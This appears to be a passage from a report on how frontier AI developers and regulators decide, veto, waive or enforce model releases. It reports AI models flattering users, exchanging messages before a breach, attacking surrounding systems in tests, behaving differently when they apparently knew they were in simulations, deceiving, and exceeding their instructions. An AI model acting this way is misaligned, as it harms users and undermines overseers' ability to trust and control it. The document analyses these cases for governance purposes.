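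| Developer and document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person they designate | Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, informed before deployment | The board, through general powers |
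| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Staff who evaluate models and draft a response plan | Governance councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | AGI Safety Council | Senior management, through general powers |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | The board, through general powers |
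| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Internal experts, sometimes with outside ones | Senior leaders | No separate body named | The board, through general powers |

Anthropic's policy has since moved on to version 3.4.

In all five, people inside the company, usually senior managers, make the first decision. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement is unusual in naming a second person beside the chief executive. The Responsible Scaling Officer's job includes approving training and deployment decisions under the policy, which is closer to a veto than an advisory group's recommendation. How much power the officer has in a disagreement would depend on who can replace them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, adds pressure from outside management because it can elect directors, but learning about a decision before a launch is a much weaker power than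 approving it.

Google DeepMind's councils spread the decision among more people. This protects it from one executive's enthusiasm but makes it hard for outsiders to tell who was responsible for a particular approval.

### How OpenAI's arrangement has changed

OpenAI has the best-documented structure, and it has changed several of its rules since April 2025. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. The framework calls for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

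The chief executive or a designated person then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI also lets leaders decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster". The group can advise and ask for evidence, but it can't make a release wait for its advice or the evidence. A group that never finished its review could otherwise hold up a model indefinitely, but OpenAI could have prevented this by giving the group a deadline and sending late cases to the board.

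Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. This gives the group's advice more force, because a chief executive who ignored a clear "no" would have to assume that colleagues might find out.

The biggest change came in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, with conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the April framework, the Safety and Security Committee could review decisions and demand reports, and the board could reverse a decision. Under the new terms, the committee itself can stop a product release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, citing the Delaware attorney general's statement.

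Two other conditions concern the directors' independence. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires that, on safety and security issues, its directors consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

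On paper this is the strongest veto among the five developers, since the committee belongs to a different legal entity with a different duty. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" at the time because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays now provides some evidence, and he said that nobody pushed back. But the dates and reasons aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee caught something that management had missed or only asked for more time to test.

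Not For Private Gain raises more practical doubts about the committee. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and about a month remained to find a second. Two recently appointed directors, who sit on both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The committee has power only over "safety and security" decisions, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count.

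The campaign's point about staffing is persuasive, although the campaign opposed the terms of the restructuring and can't see what the committee does in private. OpenAI's models passed more than 70,000 messages and files to each other before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. A few part-time directors could not have found these exchanges themselves, so their veto depended on the warnings they received. It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier incidents.

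OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 supplements the older document, which "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). The new framework refers readers to the older document's appendix for details of who decides on deployment. The one body it adds is the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risks for EU purposes. The framework doesn't describe a veto for that board, so it is unclear what would happen if the Irish directors objected to a launch that the chief executive had approved.

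Constantin reports that OpenAI's reason for rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 was that a document mostly dating from December 2023 no longer fitted its systems. In late September the published version was still the April 2025 text, which didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. An employee checking it to find out who could block a model would have got an incomplete answer.

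OpenAI's pauses also reveal little about who holds which power. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards, but The Next Web notes that it didn't say who made the August decision. In September it delayed another release over security concerns its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Advice can evidently stop a release at OpenAI when leaders agree with it, but a case in which they disagree would be a harder test of whether anyone holds a veto.

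### Does a veto create a bottleneck?

Managers often object that one reviewer with a veto will hold up the whole company. This can happen even when the reviewer has time to spare. Suppose a reviewer spends two working days on an average release and can therefore handle ten in a month of twenty working days. If nine arrive each month at random times, and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to decision in the standard queueing model is 1/(capacity − arrivals), here 1/(10 − 9), or one month.

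If the company approves routine changes in advance, so that only five releases a month need the reviewer, the average falls to four working days. The real improvement would be smaller, because the remaining cases are likely to be the difficult ones. If the company instead hires a second reviewer and still reviews all nine releases, the average falls to about two and a half days. Each reviewer is then busy less than half the time. That slack keeps the queue short, though a finance department may see it as waste.

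A reviewer also shouldn't be able to veto a release just by being slow. The company can set a deadline for each review and pass overdue cases to the reviewer's manager or a deputy. The team still has to wait for the review, but it has someone to complain to. It can also show the reviewer its plans months before launch, when they are still easy to change.

Some delay will remain, which may be worthwhile for a system that could seriously hurt people, but the meeting-title tool can skip the queue.

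### Do builders stop caring?

The other common objection is that engineers will take less care if someone else is responsible for catching their mistakes. If a team finds 90% of its serious faults and a reviewer finds 80% of the rest, 2% reach customers. If the team relaxes and finds only 50%, the same reviewer lets 10% through, which is as many as the careful team would have let through without a reviewer.

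Nobody seems to know how far AI teams relax in this way, and a drop from 90% to 50% would be extreme. The risk is still a good reason to keep the team responsible for producing evidence. The product manager should sign first to state that the system meets its requirements, and the reviewer should then try to disprove this. When the reviewer finds a serious fault, it should count as the team's failure as well as the reviewer's success. Microsoft's final security review followed the same logic.

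The company can also watch for the problem by counting the serious faults that reviewers find in each release. A rising count may only mean that the reviewers are improving or the products are getting more complicated. But if the team's own tests could have caught most of those faults, the team has probably started leaving the testing to reviewers, who should refuse to review the next release until the team has run its tests.

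## Exceptions, deadlines and changed rules

Even a reviewer with a secure job and a real veto can only enforce a rule that still applies when the release comes up for review. Suppose the shop's refund agent pays out too much in 14 of 300 attacks, which blocks its launch. The shop could still launch the agent unfixed in five ways.

| Route | What somebody does | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
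| Waiver | The risk manager permits the launch despite the failure | A failure and a reason for accepting it |
| Claim that the rule doesn't apply | The product manager calls the launch a "pilot", and the rule covers only launches | Often nothing |
| Less time for testing | The team runs 30 attacks instead of 300, and none succeeds | A pass |
| New reading | A manager decides that five payments of $90 don't break a $100 limit | A pass |
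| New text | The shop changes the rule to allow 20 successful attacks in 300 | A pass under the new rule |

A *waiver* is a recorded permission to release a system that fails a requirement. It is the only one of the five routes that always leaves a record of the failure, which people can easily question later. The others can be more tempting to a team in a hurry because they are harder to question.

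An agent is more likely to pass by luck when it faces fewer tests. One that gives in to 14 of every 300 attacks has about a 24% chance of resisting 30 in a row. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch that May, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A company can guard against shortened testing by writing the number of tests into the requirement, so that a shortened test counts as missing evidence and the launch date has to move.

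### The terms of a sound waiver

Sometimes a waiver is the safest choice. Suppose a later version of the refund agent closes a security hole that let customers read each other's addresses, but it wrongly refuses 13 of 970 valid claims, one more than the limit. Keeping the old version leaves the hole open. Switching the agent off would give staff 400 requests a day, or about 27 hours of work at four minutes each. The risk manager might sign a waiver on these terms:

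| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement not met | At most 12 wrong refusals in 970 valid claims; this version made 13 |
| Reason | The old version exposes addresses, and staff can't take over every request |
| Compensating measure | Staff recheck every refusal within one working day |
| Granted by | The risk manager, who doesn't report to the product manager |
| Expiry | After 14 days the deployment system switches the agent off |
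| Repeats | One renewal of seven days, which only the chief executive can grant |
| Log | An entry that the board sees every quarter |

The person who asks for a waiver shouldn't be able to grant it. The waiver log should also record any refusal that the chief executive overrules.

A compensating measure must protect the people the fault would hurt. Rechecking refusals does protect them, but a promise to "monitor closely" may not. Staff must also have time to carry out the measure. If the agent refuses about 40 requests a day, rechecking them takes 160 minutes, and the waiver should name the staff who will do it.

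What happens when a waiver expires matters as much as the expiry date. If the only consequence is a reminder, the agent will probably stay live. The bank regulators and the airlines both attached deadlines to their exceptions, and deployment software can enforce such deadlines automatically.

The limit on repeats is needed because small risks add up. If a fault has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident each month, accepting it for twelve months brings the chance of at least one to about 22%. People also get used to a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before Columbia's last one, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

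The log lets the company see patterns across waivers. If teams have waived one requirement in eight of their last ten releases, either the requirement is too strict or teams aren't taking it seriously, and somebody should decide which. An empty log may only mean that teams are using the other four routes.

### Whether some rules should allow no waiver

People who can grant waivers come under pressure to grant them. If nobody in the company can waive a rule, a manager with a launch date has nobody to persuade. This is a strong argument for a few absolute rules, covering harms that are severe, irreversible and impossible to reduce with a compensating measure. Some limits already work this way, since an airline can't list essential parts such as the wings as optional equipment, and no company can waive the law. METR's template bans releasing the weights of a model that could help non-experts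 make biological weapons, and an AI developer might make that ban absolute.

The objection to an absolute rule is that nobody can foresee every emergency, and that banning exceptions may only change what people argue about. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, contains no waiver procedure, although leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. People have instead disputed what its words mean and whether they cover a particular model.

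An absolute rule needs a trigger so clear that two outsiders would usually agree on whether a model had met it, and doubtful cases should be treated as meeting it. Few rules about AI are that clear now. For the rest, allowing narrow, recorded waivers is safer than having a strict rule that people quietly reinterpret to avoid it.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with a written rule that it review their most powerful models before release. Several reports describe versions of GPT-4 that bypassed that review.

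The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, but later confirmed that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. Microsoft decided to run the tests, and the software that delivered them evidently didn't require the board's approval.

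In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported two more cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Later, according to the newspaper, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. She asked the company's top lawyer, who told her he hadn't said that.

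These accounts come largely from people involved in the 2023 dispute over Altman's leadership, and the joint board's records aren't public, so we can't tell how often releases went through properly. None of the accounts describes a waiver. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, someone who wanted the release relayed a claim that the rule didn't apply, and the claim was exposed only because a colleague checked it. Such a claim should count only if it comes from the reviewer in writing.

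### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and could reinforce their doubts or anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial tended to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly "off". None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide a launch measured flattery, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

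No written rule blocked the launch, so the people running it had full discretion. OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements and even when user trials looked good.

This was an improvement because a tester's judgement could now be grounds for refusal. The promise still left open how serious a concern had to be and who would decide. Under a stricter version, any written objection from an expert tester would hold the launch until a named person outside the product team had answered it.

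### OpenAI's rival-release clause

Ten days before that update, OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium risk", and that safety experts disagreed about the changes. The new version dropped the "medium" label, rated models by capability, and allowed the release of a highly capable model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This replaced a defined level with a judgement, though the change is slightly smaller than it looks because the 2023 limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards.

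The new version also included a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI announces the change publicly.
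- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere without them. Writing an exception in advance, with conditions, is also better than inventing one during a race. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and the third condition sets the minimum for its safeguards relative to those of a careless competitor. If the competitor's safeguards stop 60% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 95%, a drop to 65% would satisfy that condition. Only the first condition would prevent that drop, and it depends on an estimate of worldwide risk that nobody can make precisely.

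The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. This less noticed provision may matter more in practice, because a rival's release could influence a normal approval without triggering the public announcement that the clause requires.

OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra in 2026 relied on the model's safeguards, not on this clause. So far, the clause has mattered mainly as a sign of how firm the other promises are.

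### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change to its rules on 24 February 2026. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put in place adequate safeguards for their capabilities. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to do so regardless of what competitors did.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

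Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had been slow to regulate. One company might not be able to achieve some of the protections planned for later models, especially those against theft by the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going.

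This last argument has some force. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the world may get equally powerful models from less careful companies. Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, which would have been less honest than rewriting the policy openly.

Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only if the company keeps it under competition. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have made the promise conditional from the start. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

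The previous version required the approval of Anthropic's board for such a change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company therefore followed its own procedure, and the rule about changing rules worked as intended. The rule about pausing had no comparable success, because Anthropic removed it before it had stopped a training run long enough for the company to lose its position.

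The effect became visible in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic may have been right, but an outsider now has to assess a long argument, which is much harder than checking whether the company has kept a promise to stop.

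### Whether OpenAI's "Critical" rule applied

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

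GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that several safety campaigners thought the breach met the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the label. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition supported the label, but acknowledged that the phrase about severity levels left room for argument.

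OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, but didn't answer the question directly. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

On the first definition, OpenAI had a reasonable case, since a break-in at one company doesn't show that a model can do the same to many critical systems. The critics' case is stronger on the second, which doesn't mention severity levels. But that case also depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the attack was "novel", and the framework defines neither word. The framework also relies on "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. The written rule was strict about what should follow the label but vague about when to apply it,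 which left that decision to OpenAI.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped required protections against the model itself misbehaving inside the company. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that these protections applied only when high cyber skill occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this ability.

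The critics' reading fits the text better. The framework lists those protections without that condition among the requirements for High models in large-scale internal use. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI could reply that a requirement should be read in light of the risk it addresses, which is a fair way to interpret many rules. But OpenAI wanted to use the model and also decided which reading applied. It would be better for somebody not involved in the release to make that decision, and for the answer to be published before the next model arrives.

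### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI handled doubt differently a few weeks later. New tests of Astra, a model then in development, led the company to conclude on 6 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It announced this the next day and began treating Astra as a model that might need the stronger protections. The text of the rule was the same as in July, when the critics had tried to show that a model met the definition. But this time OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the model didn't meet it, which is a much safer default.

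OpenAI stopped work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

The rule clearly influenced the decision, but OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face breach as a reason for its two-week pause in training. During the pause, OpenAI continued training and tests that met the new security standard, and it moved safety research to the secure systems first.

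Whether this satisfied an instruction to "halt further development" depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The instruction doesn't require OpenAI to publish that standard or get outside approval for it, and the published framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. Under such a rule, a company can end its own halt by writing down new requirements. Another part of the framework requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI judges that as well.

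The timing shows that the formal label had little effect. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. It announced that Astra met the Critical threshold on 1 September, so the main pause was over before the public learned that the rule definitely applied.

OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still working on the update when Astra reached that level, so the framework was out of date when it was most needed.

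### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. The framework allowed this if the chief executive or a designated person judged that safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the task that had led to the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that could stop a suspicious task, and accepted that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

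A model with a refusal rate of 91.5% fails to refuse about one request in twelve. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would get past them about 59% of the time. OpenAI relied on further layers to catch such attempts, including classifiers and action against suspicious accounts, so 59% isn't the chance of a successful attack. It does show why the refusal rate alone couldn't justify a release. *Path to Astra* doesn't state a minimum rate that would have blocked the launch.

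OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. The model itself went first to selected organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These limits resemble the compensating measures in a waiver, though OpenAI presented the release as meeting its rule, not as an exception to it.

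The rule forced OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and explain them, but whether they were good enough was left to discretion. Soon afterwards, on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even so, the finding is at odds with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to its intended behaviour. A rule that relies on the developer's own tests can't settle such a disagreement.

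### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive and more willing to exceed its instructions. It had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

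This is the best example here of a safety test stopping a finished model. The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer event, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety worries, which makes it less likely that the decision was made for publicity.

The rule that applied is harder to identify. The Preparedness Framework treats lying to users as evidence against a model's alignment but sets no maximum score. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode fits the case more closely, since it named deception as a reason to block a launch. The outcome is consistent with that promise, although OpenAI referred only to a "bar" in its public explanation. Altman or someone he had designated again had authority over the final decision. Without a published number, that decision probably depended mostly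 on discretion, which this time favoured caution.

OpenAI held back one version but planned to build later models on the same base. By 18 November it had rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to related coverage in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A gate succeeds when a refusal leads to a better version, but the next version counts as better only if the company holds it to the same standard.

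Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only a limited release in autumn 2026. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, governance councils review models that reach its capability thresholds. But the limited release alone doesn't show whether a council required the limit or managers chose it for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power. Google would need to identify the threshold, the body that applied it and the condition for wider access before the release could count as evidence that a rule worked.

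### Learning, or proof that the rule never bound

Developers have a good argument for changing their rules. Nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would do, and a company that kept every old threshold would waste effort on tests that no longer measured the danger. METR lists a process for updates among the common elements of frontier safety policies, so readers could expect the policies to change. Some changes were plainly responses to mistakes. For example, OpenAI made its review stricter after it released a flattering model, having had no test for flattery that could block a release.

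The opposing view is that a rule is shown to work only when it stops something its owner badly wants to do. If the company rewrites it at that point, outsiders who relied on it never had the protection they thought they had. On this view, Anthropic's promise to pause described what the company hoped to do while pausing required little sacrifice.

The direction and timing of a change help to tell the two apart. A stricter rule after a failure is usually learning. A looser rule introduced just as the old one is about to constrain the company is suspect, particularly if the company could have foreseen the reason for it when writing the original. By this standard, the GPT-4o change looks like learning. Anthropic gave serious reasons for its revision, and gave them openly, but the revision is mostly evidence that its promise to pause wasn't binding. Kaplan may be right that pausing alone would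 achieve little, but the 2023 promise was valuable only if it was binding.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. Its framework contributed to a delay, and the company gave up a planned launch in September. In each case, though, the people bound by the rule also decided what it meant and when they had satisfied it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios also quoted Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who thought the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Market pressure is likely to have this influence when the rules leave most decisions to the company's discretion.

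A company can revise its rules as it learns without letting a team escape a rule it has just failed. Stricter changes can take effect at once, but looser ones should wait, perhaps ninety days, and shouldn't apply to any release already under review. Similarly, Microsoft's teams could tighten their bug bar but not relax it near the launch. The company should publish the old and new texts side by side, with the reason for each change and the name of whoever approved it. If the shop decides that a limit of 12 wrong refusals is too strict, the new limit can apply to a later version of the agent, but the team still has to fix the fault in the version that made 13 or ask for a waiver.

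## Enforcement from outside the company

A company that can rewrite its own rules may need outsiders to enforce them. Outsiders can do this in four ways, but few of these let them stop a release before it happens.

| Route | Example | Who can stop a release, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids release until the company meets conditions | EU rules for high-risk AI | Usually the company itself, before sale; an outside certifier for some products; regulators afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
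| The law makes a company publish its rules and follow them | California's SB 53 | Nobody outside, before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A regulator's order imposes a review | The 2020 order against Meta | Meta's own reviewers, before launch | Civil penalties |
| An assessor or customer demands evidence | OpenAI's embedded assessments | A customer can refuse to buy; an assessor can only report | A lost sale or bad publicity |

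### Laws that forbid a release until the company meets conditions

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal release gate for ordinary AI products. It places strict duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or grades students, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The imaginary bank's loan-scoring model would be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be, because handling refunds isn't among the listed uses.

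Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Before the test, the bank might write down that the model may reject at most 5% of past borrowers who repaid their loans. If the result were 7%, the bank couldn't then raise the limit to 8%. But the Act leaves the bank to choose the original limit and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a careless bank can choose a limit that is easy to meet.

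Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider is also legally required to complete a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, record-keeping, human oversight and security. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside certifiers, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed an outside certificate. If a certifier refuses, the product can't legally go on sale.

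Self-assessment still has some force. The provider has to sign a declaration that the system complies, and regulators can demand the supporting documentation and order the provider to withdraw the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act also lets a national authority grant a form of waiver, which allows a release before the assessment is complete, but only for a limited time and for exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives.

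Classification is a weak point here, as it was at the US banks that classed their AI models as low risk. A provider may decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a minor task, such as preparing paperwork for a human decision. The provider must document its reasoning but doesn't need anyone's approval first.

These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards companies would rely on weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline.

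The US federal government applies a similar rule to its own use of AI. Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

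An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB. These terms are sensible, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so may want the system to go ahead. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt under certain conditions, which gives a team without enough test results an incentive to call its system a pilot.

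The memo sets no fine, so enforcement depends on OMB, Congress and the agency's own officials. A private vendor may still lose the agency as a customer if its product lacks the necessary evidence.

### Laws that hold a company to its own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It mainly covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

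The law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify those companies' claims. Part of the aim is to gather evidence for later laws. This suits a field in which companies have most of the technical knowledge. However, no official approves a model before launch, and only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest of the large developers.

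The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those protections didn't apply to this model, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no penalty seems to have become public since.

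Even if the critics read the framework correctly, the case would not be easy to win under SB 53. For example, the law's ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The law's main contribution is that a court could now decide what the framework means, whereas OpenAI had the final say before 2026.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to refuse 95% of dangerous requests has clearly broken its promise if it refuses only 94%, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" can nearly always claim to have kept it. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Singer and colleagues treat the required level of detail as a choice California still has to make. The state should probably require at least a stated threshold and a named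 decision-maker, because otherwise the companies with the vaguest rules will face the least legal risk.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the final law, the state can fine a developer for ignoring its published framework, but can't block a dangerous model that the framework allows.

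Illinois goes further than California in checking compliance. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Such audits address part of a weakness in California's approach, which is that the state may not know a company has broken its rules unless an employee or a campaign group notices.

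The EU is stricter with the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act places binding duties on their developers, who can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

The code requires a decision that works much like a release gate. A developer defines in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, usually by dividing each risk into tiers based on a model's capabilities. It then assesses the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must not go ahead with the model's development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining the decision.

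However, the developer still decides whether to release its model. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but makes exceptions when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The AI Office can question the developer's reasoning, but the developer doesn't need its approval to launch.

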